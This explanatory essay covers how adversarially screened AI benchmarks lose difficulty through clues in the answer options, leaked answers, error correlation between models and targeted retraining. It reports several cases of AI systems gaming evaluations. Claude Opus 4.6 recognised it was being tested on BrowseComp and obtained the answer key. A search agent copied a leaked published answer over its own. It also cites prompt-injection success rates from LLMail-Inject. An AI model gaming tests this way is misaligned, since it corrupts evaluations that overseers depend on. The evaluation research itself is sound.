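A model can pick up part of the gain without knowing what M answered, just by making different choices. Suppose N knows nothing about the questions and its answers coincide with M's on a share s of them. N is wrong on all of those. If it chooses at random among the remaining options on the others, its score is (1 − s)/(k − 1). With three options:

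- a model that agrees with M 60% of the time scores 20%;
- a model that picks at random agrees with M a third of the time and scores 33%;
- a model that agrees with M only 10% of the time scores 45%.

RoBERTa's below-chance score on Adversarial NLI fits the low end of this range. At the high end, N has no skill at the task but scores 45%, which could be mistaken for modest skill because guessing gives 33%. A developer could accidentally produce such a score by training a model to avoid M's typical mistakes.

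### Endings written by an older model

SWAG contains another kind of clue, because a language model wrote its wrong answers. A typical question describes a woman sitting down at a piano on stage and offers four endings for the next sentence, one of which is the real caption of the next moment in the video. For each question, Zellers and colleagues drew 1,023 candidate endings from a small LSTM language model. Adversarial filtering then lowered the accuracy of the simple style classifiers from about 60% to near the chance level of 25%.

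BERT appeared within months and scored over 86%, almost as high as people. The researchers behind *HellaSwag*, three of whom had also built SWAG, then investigated how BERT had done it. They trained and tested BERT on damaged versions of the questions:

| Version of SWAG | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Context kept, words within each ending shuffled | Less than 10 points lower |
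| Context removed | 74.8% |
| Context removed and words shuffled | 60.4% |

Even without the context or word order, BERT beat the best earlier model, which had scored just under 60% on intact questions. The endings alone therefore contained enough information to answer most of the questions. But the researchers retrained BERT for each version, so the table shows how much a model can learn from the clues, not how much BERT relied on them when it had the full question.

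BERT needed only 64 training examples to pass the earlier model, but more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. The researchers took this as a sign that BERT was learning the dataset's quirks, since a model that already had common sense should not need thousands of examples.

They traced the problem to the LSTM that had written the endings. When they repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, they could not get its accuracy below about 75%, because even the best of the LSTM's endings differed from human writing in ways BERT could detect. Filtering can only select from the wrong answers it is given, and all of these carried traces of the LSTM. With endings from GPT, a stronger text generator, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

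For HellaSwag, GPT therefore wrote the wrong endings and BERT-Large screened them. The researchers also added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides, and used endings two sentences long, because at that length people could easily spot the wrong ones but BERT could not. People answered 95.6% of the new questions correctly and BERT-Large 47.3%. A copy of BERT-Large trained on SWAG scored only 34.6%, which suggests that it had learned little general common sense from SWAG. Part of that drop has other causes, since the WikiHow material was new to the model and the questions had been screened against BERT.

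The researchers expected HellaSwag to face the same problem. In one trial, they screened WikiHow questions with the smaller BERT-Base, and BERT-Large then scored 63% on them. They estimated that reaching human accuracy with 2019 methods would take a billion GPU hours. They also warned that future models might succeed "only by picking up on spurious patterns".

### HellaSwag without its passages

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues tested for such patterns in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025, first released as *What the HellaSwag?*) by deleting the passage and leaving only the four endings. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. Replacing the passage with "Lorem ipsum" filler text gave similar results. For 18% of the questions, all ten models chose the correct ending without the passage.

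They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash review the 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and compared a sample of its judgements with people's. It found an utterly implausible wrong ending in 85% of the questions, such as one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" for a car seat. It found more than one acceptable answer in 8% and a wrong ending better than the official answer in about 1%.

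Spelling and grammar errors are a usable but not strong clue to the right ending. The review found language errors in at least one wrong ending in 69% of questions, and in the right ending in 24%. This comparison overstates the clue because each question has three wrong endings. If errors were independent, about 32% of individual wrong endings would contain one. Length is another clue. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 was right 72% of the time when the right ending was the longest and 59% otherwise.

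The 68% does not mean that models solve two thirds of HellaSwag by a shortcut. It includes questions that a model got wrong both times, and a model that understands the passage may reach the same right answer that the clue would have given it. A better check is to take the questions a model missed without the passage and see how many it gets right once the passage is back. The breakdown that Chizhov and colleagues give for each model allows this calculation:

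| Model and method | With passage | Without passage | Right with passage, among those missed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, rating each ending separately | 62% | 47% | about 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, rating each ending separately | 84% | 62% | about 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, choosing from all four | 92% | 70% | about 83% |
| OLMo 2 32B, choosing from all four | 86% | 50% | about 82% |

Guessing would score 25% to 33% in the last column, depending on whether the model avoided its previous mistake. The small Llama model scored barely higher, so the passage helped it little when the endings misled it. The larger models used the passage well, so their high scores do not come from the clues alone. Still, the clues make it hard to tell how much common sense a score of 92% represents.

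Other models can extract much more from the endings. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a fairly small model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset that Chizhov and colleagues had cleaned to reduce such problems. Cleaning had lowered the scores of models without this training, but the trained model used clues that the cleaning had missed.

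The same problem affects MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options. Without seeing the questions, Chandak and colleagues' specially trained model scored 39% on the original MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. The added text seems to have made the right option easier to recognise, even though more options should make a test harder to guess. Without the special training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues note that a model that can use such a shortcut does not necessarily use it when it can also read the question.

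### True answers that look true

When people write questions to fool a model, they can leave patterns of their own in the wording. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Its builders filtered 437 of these against GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, but not the other 380. *TruthfulQA* (2021) reports scores for the two groups separately.

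The builders mainly intended models to answer in their own words. To help with marking, they wrote several right and wrong reference answers for each question, many of them paraphrases of one another. They also used these answers to make a multiple-choice version, with one right answer and usually four or five wrong ones.

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) showed that two simple rules often find the right option without the question. One rule discards any option that implies another. For example, two of the four options for the meaning of "Puff the Magic Dragon" say in different words that the song is about smoking marijuana. Only one option can be right, so both of these must be wrong. The other rule picks the odd one out. For a question about what happens to a person who stares at their reflection in a lake, five options predict that the person will fall in, drown, die or fall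 in love, so the rule picks the remaining one, that nothing will happen.

Turner and Kurzeja calculated that the two rules together could reach 79.6% accuracy on 256 questions, compared with 22% for guessing and about 60% for GPT-4 at its release. They later noted that a labelling mistake may have made the 79.6% slightly too high. When Gemini 1.5 Pro actually applied the rules to the options alone, it got about two thirds right.

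These clues come from the way the builders wrote the options, not from screening against GPT-3. Another pattern is more closely tied to the aim of writing questions that models get wrong. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of the benchmark's wording, found that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. When a question tempts people to believe a myth, the right answer is often "no", and a model can learn this pattern without knowing which myths are false.

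TruthfulQA's builders responded to the flaw before Turner and Kurzeja published. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released a version with one right and one wrong option per question, similar in length and format where possible. They found that scores on the two versions were closely related and that nearly all models did better on the new one. They argued that capable models would have done better on the old version if its extra options had helped them find the answer. Evans, Chua and Lin concluded that past results were probably valid, but recommended the new version in case later models exploited the flaw.

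This argument rules out heavy use of the shortcut but not moderate use, because random guessing is right 50% of the time on the new version. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest. It would score 80% on the new version and, without clues, 68% on the old version, which has five options per question. If the clues doubled its success on the questions it doesn't know, from 20% to 40%, it would score 76% on the old version. That score is inflated by eight points but still below 80%. The old version would produce the higher score only if the clues let the model answer more than half of those questions correctly.

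The original scoring method gives Evans and colleagues a better defence of the early results. It had the model rate each answer separately, so the model could not compare the options to find the odd one out. Showing all the options at once became common only later.

The revised version still contains clues. Chandak and colleagues trained their model on half of it, again without the questions, and the model scored 83% on the other half. Neither of two options can be the odd one out, so the model must have used other differences between true and false answers. Because this model was specially trained, its score doesn't show that the leading models scored well in the same way.

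### Answers that later models can look up

A question can also become easier because the test conditions change. The models that screened submissions to Humanity's Last Exam answered without searching the web. AI agents can now search during a test, and copies of a benchmark's questions and answers may be online after its release.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave Humanity's Last Exam to three search agents from the company Perplexity and recorded every page the agents retrieved. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark with its answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case an agent worked out its own answer, saw that the published one differed, and gave the published one.

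The agents were more accurate on these questions than on the others, by over 10 points for one agent and 20 for another. But the leaked questions might simply be easier, so Han and colleagues ran the same questions again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is much better evidence that the leaked answers mattered. The rerun also showed an effect on GPQA, a science test on which the first comparison had shown no benefit.

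Even if the drop was 15 percentage points, it applied to about 3% of the questions, so it moved the overall score by only about half a point. Web search as a whole made a far bigger difference, roughly tripling one agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam. Some of that gain may come from leaks on other sites, but much of it could be ordinary research. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the result may not apply to them.

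*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond Hugging Face to exam sites and forums. It distinguished search results that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the paper's main agent found the answer outright for nearly a quarter of the questions, and it got about 98% of those questions right.

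They put the inflation at up to 4%, on a set of 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no benchmark-related page appeared in the results (20.8%). The gap is weak evidence of inflation because those 77 questions may differ in difficulty from the rest. The agent found the answer outright on only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two percentage points to its score.

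Han and colleagues recommended testing search agents on benchmarks designed for search, such as BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's builders confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve the questions.

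BrowseComp had the same weakness. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out during a run that it was being tested, identified the benchmark as BrowseComp and obtained answers from the benchmark's answer key. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes this as undermining the integrity of AI evaluation.

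The corrections in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model show that the score depended little on such episodes. For the multi-agent version, an improved detector flagged 11 problems that the system had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The system still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, the detector flagged three more solutions than before. Anthropic marked all three wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

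An earlier detector had missed these cases, so the new one may have missed others. But unless it missed many, Claude's BrowseComp score is not mainly due to finding the key. The larger concern is that later models may be better at recognising a test and at hiding how they solved it.

### Telling a shortcut from a skill

A high score limits how much a shortcut can explain. Suppose a classifier that sees only the answer options gets 700 of 1,000 four-option questions right, and a new model scores 90%. Even if the model used the same clue to get all 700 of those right, it also got 200 of the other 300 right, or 67%, where guessing would average 25%. Publishing the score on those 300 questions separately would show how well the model does when the clue fails.

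Researchers usually check the answer options for clues by hiding the question, and sometimes they find none. Chizhov and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B scored 59% on WinoGrande with the sentence and 50%, exactly chance, without it. WinoGrande's options are single words or names, which leave little room for clues. The sentence may still contain clues that this test can't detect.

A builder can also hide the options and ask the model to answer in its own words. Chandak and colleagues give an MMLU-Pro question on which DeepSeek V3 chose the right option but gave a wrong answer when the options were hidden. They also found that several models changed rank when tested this way. A lower score does not prove that a model was using a shortcut, because comparing options is a legitimate way to reason and producing an answer is harder than recognising one.

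Shuffling the order of the options catches a model that has memorised the letter of the right answer or that favours one position. Chizhov and colleagues shuffled HellaSwag's options to catch memorised letters. Changing the order does not test for clues in the wording, because those clues move with the options. Shuffling the words inside each option, as the HellaSwag researchers did with SWAG, does test for them. If accuracy hardly falls, the model can find many of the answers from word choice alone.

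None of these checks detects a model that gains just by differing from M. To detect that, a builder needs fresh questions of the same kind that no model has screened. If N leads M by 40 points on the screened questions and by 2 on the fresh ones, most of its lead came from the screening. TruthfulQA's 380 unfiltered questions partly serve this purpose, because none was kept or dropped based on GPT-3's answers. They can't be used to detect clues in the answers' wording, because the same people wrote the options for both the filtered and unfiltered questions.

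*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies the idea to search. It first gave BrowseComp questions to recent models without any tools. The models answered between 20% and 45% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. They had either seen the answers in training or knew enough about the world to work them out. The paper stresses the second possibility, since a model with broad knowledge can guess a likely answer and then search only to confirm it.

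The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. They used human testers instead of models to judge difficulty, and dropped a question if any of three testers solved it within 30 minutes. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the ranking of models changed.

The drop might simply reflect that the new questions are harder to research, since the researchers deliberately chose obscure events that fewer web pages cover. But they report that people needed about as much effort on the new questions as on BrowseComp, so knowledge that models already had probably accounts for a good part of their BrowseComp scores. Using that knowledge is a real ability and not cheating, but BrowseComp was built to measure the ability to search.

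## Fooling one fixed model and fooling later ones

A screened question can become easy because it contains a clue, because its answer is online, or because later models lack the weakness that made the screening model fail. A benchmark stays hard only if models that weren't used for screening also fail its questions, and the degree to which they do is called transfer.

### Measuring transfer

Transfer to a later model N can be measured by comparing N's failure rate on the questions that the screening model M got wrong with its failure rate on the whole pool. In the first section's example, M answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and N correctly answered 120 of the other 300. If N is as accurate as M overall, it fails 30% of the pool but 60% of M's failures. If N's failures were independent of M's, N would fail 30% of both.

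Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models fail together. They apply it to models that judge whether claims are true, but it holds for any pool of questions. Let f_M and f_N be the two failure rates on the pool, and let ρ be the correlation between the failures. The share of questions that both models fail is

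f_M·f_N + ρ·√[f_M(1 − f_M)·f_N(1 − f_N)].

Dividing by f_M gives N's failure rate on M's failures:

f_N + ρ·√[f_N(1 − f_N)(1 − f_M)/f_M].

If both models fail the same share f of the pool, this becomes f + ρ(1 − f). In the example, f is 0.3 and the result is 0.6, so ρ is about 0.43. The same correlation multiplies N's failure rate by more when failures are rare. If both models failed only 10% of the pool, N would fail about 49% of M's failures, nearly five times its usual rate.

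The calculation requires N's answers to the questions the builder discarded, so it is impossible if those questions are lost.

A high failure rate for N still leaves open why M failed. There are three possible sources:

- **Quirks of M.** An accident of training or an unlucky attempt made M miss the question. Other models are no more likely than usual to miss it.
- **Weaknesses of the time.** Models built in the same period learn from similar data by similar methods, so they tend to miss the same questions. A later model may not.
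- **Lasting difficulty.** The question is hard for any system, and only this keeps a benchmark hard.

When a benchmark is built from questions that one model, M, got wrong, testing a retrained copy of M shows how much of the benchmark's difficulty was a quirk of one training run. Testing other developers' models from the same period shows how much of the difficulty M's contemporaries share, but only later models can show how much of it lasts. A wrong answer key can make a question seem lastingly hard, because even better models are marked wrong on it.

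### One failure among seven models

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), allows an unusually direct measurement because it reports scores on both the full pool and the screened questions. It presents a set of tests about Taiwan, one of which covers everyday matters such as food, transit rules and public figures. Seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, answered 2,665 four-option questions. The researchers kept the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong and dropped the 969 that all seven got right.

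The number of dropped questions already shows that the models tended to answer the same questions correctly. They averaged 73.2% on the full pool. If their errors had been independent, there would have been only about 290 questions that all seven answered correctly, less than a third of the actual number.

To test whether the selection carries over to a model that did not vote, Huang and colleagues then left out one of the seven models, screened the pool with the other six, and scored the one they had left out. The last column below gives each model's score on the final benchmark, which its own vote helped select. The published results omit one of the seven models, Llama-3.1-405B.

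| Model left out | Questions kept by the other six | Its score on all 2,665 | Its score on the kept questions | Average score of the other six | Its score on the final 1,696 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 1,679 | 83.9% | 75.4% | 54.7% | 74.6% |
| gemma-4-31B | 1,633 | 73.9% | 61.3% | 56.2% | 59.0% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 1,643 | 70.9% | 56.1% | 57.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1,599 | 70.1% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 53.1% |
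| gpt-oss-120b | 1,622 | 69.3% | 54.2% | 57.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,505 | 66.2% | 52.9% | 54.7% | 46.9% |

Llama-3.3-70B, the weakest model, failed 33.8% of the full pool but 47.1% of the 1,505 questions that at least one other model had missed. It also failed 191 (about 16%) of the 1,160 questions that all six others answered correctly. Mistral-Large-675B, the most accurate of the six models in the table, failed only 17 (about 1.7%) of the 986 questions that all the other panel members answered correctly.

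Llama-3.3-70B's own vote added those 191 questions to the benchmark. The model had failed all of them, so its score fell from 52.9% to 46.9% (52.9 × 1,505 / 1,696). This own-vote penalty ranged from 0.8 to 3.2 points for the other five models.

Huang and colleagues report that the left-out models rank in the same order as on the full pool, but one pair does switch places. Nemotron-Super-120B led Gemma-3-27B by 0.8 points on the full pool and trails it by 0.2 points in the left-out test. Differences that small don't reliably separate two models, and each left-out score comes from a slightly different set of questions.

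Huang and colleagues also point out that the four weaker models scored within three points of the average of the other six. This is weaker evidence, because that average depends on how good those six are, and their own votes had lowered it. The panel also still contained relatives of some left-out models, such as gemma-4-31B when Gemma-3-27B was left out.

The test of Qwen3.8-27B avoids these problems because neither it nor a related model was among the seven used to screen the questions. It scored 72.0% on the full pool and 59.0% on the final benchmark, which consists of the questions that at least one of the seven models missed. It therefore missed 41% of those questions, but only about 5% of the questions that all seven had answered correctly. This shows that the screen selected questions that were also harder for an outside model.

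On the final benchmark, Qwen3.8-27B ties with gemma-4-31B, which had led by 1.9 points on the full pool. That lead probably disappeared because gemma-4-31B's own vote helped select the questions, since the model scored 61.3% on the questions selected by the other six models' votes. Huang and colleagues instead read the tie as a sign that the ranking survived.

### Why a lenient rule may carry over better

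OpenTWBench's rule is lenient because it keeps a question if even one of the seven screening models answers it wrong. If Llama-3.3-70B had been the only screening model, the test would have had about 900 questions and Llama would have scored zero. About a fifth of the test would have been 191 questions that all six other models answered correctly, which mainly expose errors specific to Llama.

Under the lenient rule, those 191 questions make up only 11% of the test. They lower Llama's score but barely affect comparisons among the other panel members, which all answer them correctly. The rule also keeps many questions of medium difficulty, so scores stay far from chance and the ranking stays clear.

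A rule that required all seven models to fail would exclude questions that exploit the quirks of a single model. But all seven would then score zero on the answers used for screening, and faulty questions would make up a larger share of the test. The test would also be harder for other models. In ARCH-B, the building-recognition test, outside models did worse on questions that more of the screening models had missed. A strict rule is therefore better for producing a hard test, but a lenient rule better preserves comparisons between models. Huang and colleagues did not try a stricter rule on their pool, so the lenient rule's advantage for comparisons remains an inference from one benchmark.

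All the models in these tests were available when Huang and colleagues fixed the panel in August 2026. The results show transfer between models of the same period, and newer models soon scored well above the panel's range.

### Three screening models of rising strength

Older experiments show what happened to screened questions as models improved. The models date from about 2012 to 2020 and are far weaker than current ones, but the researchers could control the comparison closely.

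*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) repeated the same adversarial collection with three screening models of increasing strength, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. All three were trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are phrases in a Wikipedia paragraph. A model failed a question if its answer overlapped too little with the phrase the crowdworker had marked as the answer. Workers fooled BiDAF on 59% of attempts, BERT on 47% and RoBERTa on 44%.

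Each of the three screening models produced a test of 1,000 questions, keeping only those that other people could answer. Bartolo and colleagues then retrained each model on SQuAD from new random starting points and gave the copies all three tests. The scores below count only answers that exactly match the marked phrase.

| Who answered | Unscreened SQuAD questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
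|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original screening model | not applicable | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained BiDAF | 56.7% | 11.6% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Retrained BERT | 74.8% | 46.4% | 24.4% | 17.3% |
| Retrained RoBERTa | 73.2% | 48.9% | 31.3% | 16.1% |
| People | not reported | 62.6% | 63.9% | 58.7% |

Each screening model can first be compared with its own copy, which differs from it only by chance variation in training. The copies scored between 12% and 24% on questions that the originals had all failed, so that part of the difficulty came from quirks of one training run. This gain resembles the retest gain, except that the model itself has changed slightly.

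Most of the remaining difficulty in the BiDAF test was specific to models of BiDAF's time. BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained on large amounts of general text before SQuAD, scored 46% and 49%, closing most of the gap to the human score of 63%. Bartolo and colleagues warned that tests built with weaker models risk becoming outdated in this way.

The questions written against BERT remained more difficult. RoBERTa scored 31% on them, only seven points more than the BERT copy and less than half the human score. BERT failed the questions written against RoBERTa almost exactly as often as a copy of RoBERTa did. These two models of the same generation shared many weaknesses, and a builder who had tested only these two might have concluded that the questions would stay difficult.

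Difficulty also transferred more from strong models to weak ones than the reverse. BiDAF scored about 8% on both tests it had not screened. A question that a strong model gets wrong will usually defeat a weaker one too, but a weak model's failures are much less useful for predicting which questions a stronger model will get wrong.

The table measures transfer only approximately, because the screened questions were not selected from the unscreened SQuAD questions. Workers write differently when they are trying to fool a model. The longest run of words that a question shared with its paragraph averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and between 2.0 and 2.2 in the screened tests. Some of the drop in scores therefore comes from how workers wrote the questions, and would have appeared even without the final screen.

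### The bend in ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A is a set of web pictures that ResNet-50 classifiers misread, and it shows what can happen when the screen removes nearly all the quirks. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each picture. They deleted the picture if either classifier got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. A limit on repeats of the same mistake cut these to 1,452, from which people picked 80 clear ones. The full set has 7,500 pictures in 200 classes, and the team estimates that people identify about 90% of them.

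A newly trained ResNet-50 scored only 2.2%, compared with 12% to 24% for the retrained copies in *Beat the AI*. Few pictures were kept because of random errors, since the classifiers had twenty chances to get each one right. Many other classifiers did no better, including AlexNet (1.8%), VGG-19 (2.1%) and DenseNet-121 (2.2%). The same kinds of classifier usually score at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures of these classes. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that classifiers share weaknesses.

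This was true of classifiers about as good as ResNet-50 or worse, but the paper's own results already included designs that did better. Res2Net-152, a redesigned relative of ResNet, scored 22.4%. DeiT-base, which uses a different architecture called a transformer, scored 28.2% after training only on the standard ImageNet collection.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plotted scores on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures in a study of 204 classifiers. Scores on ImageNet-A stayed close to chance (0.5%) up to about ResNet-50's level of accuracy. Above that level they climbed steeply, and among the most accurate classifiers each extra point on ordinary pictures came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

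A simple model shows why such a bend appears. Suppose the questions in a pool have a fixed order of difficulty, and each model answers everything up to its own level. If the screening model answers a share a of the pool, then a model that answers a share x scores zero on the screened test when x is no greater than a. When x is greater than a, it scores

(x − a) / (1 − a).

If the screening model is 90% accurate, each extra point on the pool is worth ten points on the screened test. Suppose models improve by two points a year:

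| Year | Accuracy on the full pool | Score on the screened test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 0% |
| 2 | 88% | 0% |
| 3 (the screening model) | 90% | 0% |
| 4 | 92% | 20% |
| 5 | 94% | 40% |
| 6 | 96% | 60% |

A chart of the screened scores shows no progress until year 3 and then a gain of 20 points a year. A reader could easily mistake the flat part for a basic limit of the technology and the steep part for a breakthrough, although the models improved at the same pace throughout. The screened scores are still informative, because in this simple case a score of 20% means that the new model has fixed a fifth of the screening model's errors. But only scores on the full pool show that the screening model's errors made up a tenth of the task.

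Examples do not fall in the same order of difficulty for every real model. If the models' failures were independent, every later model would score the same on the screened test as on the pool, and there would be no bend. The sharp bend in ImageNet-A suggests that failures transferred almost completely to weaker classifiers, and that transfer fell quickly as classifiers got stronger.

Taori and colleagues contrast this with test sets that nobody had screened against a model, such as ImageNetV2, which researchers built by repeating ImageNet's original procedure to collect new pictures. Classifiers lost fewer points on ImageNetV2 at first, but later classifiers were slow to recover those points. Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering does not necessarily make a test harder in a lasting way, and they cite BERT's quick success on SWAG as a parallel.

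### Do recent models fail together?

These image classifiers and reading models are long obsolete, so benchmark builders today need to know whether language models share weaknesses to the same degree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, where 71 models answered MMLU's four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

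Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion about stronger models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

This suggests that screening with strong models finds misconceptions that other strong models share. But Kim and colleagues measured how often wrong answers match, not how often two models fail the same question, so their figures do not measure transfer directly. Some of the agreement may also come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake, and this will happen more often with better models.

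Gorbett and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlated among 15 open-weight models that judged true and false claims. They inferred which claims each model treated as true from its internal activations. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If those correlations held for a pool in which M and N each fail 30% of the questions, N would fail about 55% of the questions M fails if they were from the same family, and 48% if they were not. Both figures are well above 30%, and the difference between them is modest. A builder who screens with one developer's model will therefore also select many questions that other developers' models fail.

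How much models share also depends on the task:

- *Forecasting.* *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. For people, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. Part of any such correlation arises because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.
- *A mixed set of 62 tasks.* *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested deviated in very similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini were exceptions, with a correlation of only 0.12 between them, although the forecasting study had put theirs at 0.74.
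- *Leaderboard questions.* Li cites a study that compared descendants of Llama and Qwen with the same total score. In five of six benchmarks, the two groups differed greatly in how well they did on more than a third of the questions.

A benchmark builder therefore can't tell from the models' names how often examples that fool one will also fool another, and has to test the examples themselves on some models that weren't used to build the benchmark.

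High correlation also makes a question that the whole panel fails more likely to be failed by other models of the time, but it makes the panel's failure weaker evidence that the question is hard for any system. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. If each model has an even chance of failing a question, nine independent models would all fail it 0.2% of the time, while two would both fail it 25% of the time. If Kohli's finding also holds for answering questions, a unanimous failure by a large panel may be little more informative than a failure by two unrelated models.

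### Old failures cited as current ones

Researchers can keep citing a low score long after better models have appeared. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that language researchers trying to resist hype often describe current systems as less capable than they are. One of his main examples is the 2017 study in which Jia and Liang misled reading systems by adding a sentence to each paragraph. Later papers kept citing this result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although the models tested predated BERT.

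Delays in research make this worse. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. The choice of model could change the conclusion. On one small test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance and the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. A reader who compared the latest successes with the latest published weaknesses would be comparing different generations of models without knowing it.

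A second problem with screened benchmarks is that their builders chose the questions to make a particular model fail. Bowman calls absolute scores on such tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". He points out that even a careful person sometimes disagrees with the majority answer, so a builder could make a test from only those questions, and that person would score zero. Yet he found papers that cited results on Adversarial NLI as proof that language models ignore negation, without mentioning how its builders collected the questions.

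The OpenTWBench results show that Bowman's word "meaningless" is too strong for the scores of models unrelated to the screening model, though it fits the screening model's own score well. GPT-4o's 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam is poor evidence of what AI can do today, because GPT-4o is an old model and helped to screen the questions.

He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current models, and whether the test's builders set out to trick that model or a similar one. He doesn't ask the same for reported successes because, he argues, developers deliberately carry successes over from one generation of models to the next but have no reason to preserve failures.

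Developers may still fail to remove these weaknesses. Bowman saw no reason to expect that larger models would satisfactorily resolve biases about race and gender. His figures for Jia and Liang's test also show a weakness that shrank but remained. On the harder version of the test, the best 2017 system he lists scored 39, while XLNet, a 2019 model, scored 69, with about half the errors. But XLNet scored 89 on the original questions, so the added sentences still lowered its score by 20 points.

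In a more recent example from security, *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that malicious inputs collected against earlier models still succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5 mini and 22% of the time against GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. GPT-5's failure rate was at most 0.2% on the other security benchmarks for AI agents that the paper cites. This gap shows that old failures can remain a serious test of a newer model, although it doesn't measure transfer exactly because the other benchmarks use different inputs.

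## Training on the failures and collecting again

Developers can collect examples of a weakness and train on them instead of waiting for it to fade in later models. People record a model's failures, the developer trains the next model on similar cases, its score on the recorded failures rises, and people look for new failures. The score may rise because the model has improved at the underlying skill, or because the training fixed the recorded failures and little else.

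### A repair and a patch

In the first section's example, M got 300 questions wrong. Suppose 60 of them ask for the number of days between two dates. The developer trains M on thousands of similar questions, and the new version gets 50 of the 60 right. Its score on the screened test rises from zero to 17%.

| Questions | M | After a repair | After a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 recorded failures about dates | 0 correct | 50 | 50 |
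| 240 other recorded failures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 700 questions that M answered correctly | 700 | 700 | 650 |
| 100 new date questions by other writers | 40 | 85 | 45 |

The patched version might subtract one date from the other whenever a question mentions days. This works for most of the recorded failures, but it gives a wrong answer when both the first and the last day count, and it introduces errors on some questions that mention days for another reason. On the full pool of 1,000 questions, the repaired version gets 750 right and the patched version gets 700, the same as M. Both versions score 17% on the screened test, so a developer needs the last two rows of the table to tell them apart.

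Kiela and colleagues report a check of this kind from Dynabench, their platform for adversarial collection. In each of four rounds, trained analysts wrote statements to mislead a hate-speech detector, which the team then retrained. For about half the entries in the last three rounds, the analysts also made a small edit that reversed the correct label, partly to keep the detector from learning the habits of a few writers. The final detector scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate suite of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's creators had tested. This is good evidence that retraining repaired the detector, although diagnostic cases don't show how it handles ordinary posts.

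### A randomised trial

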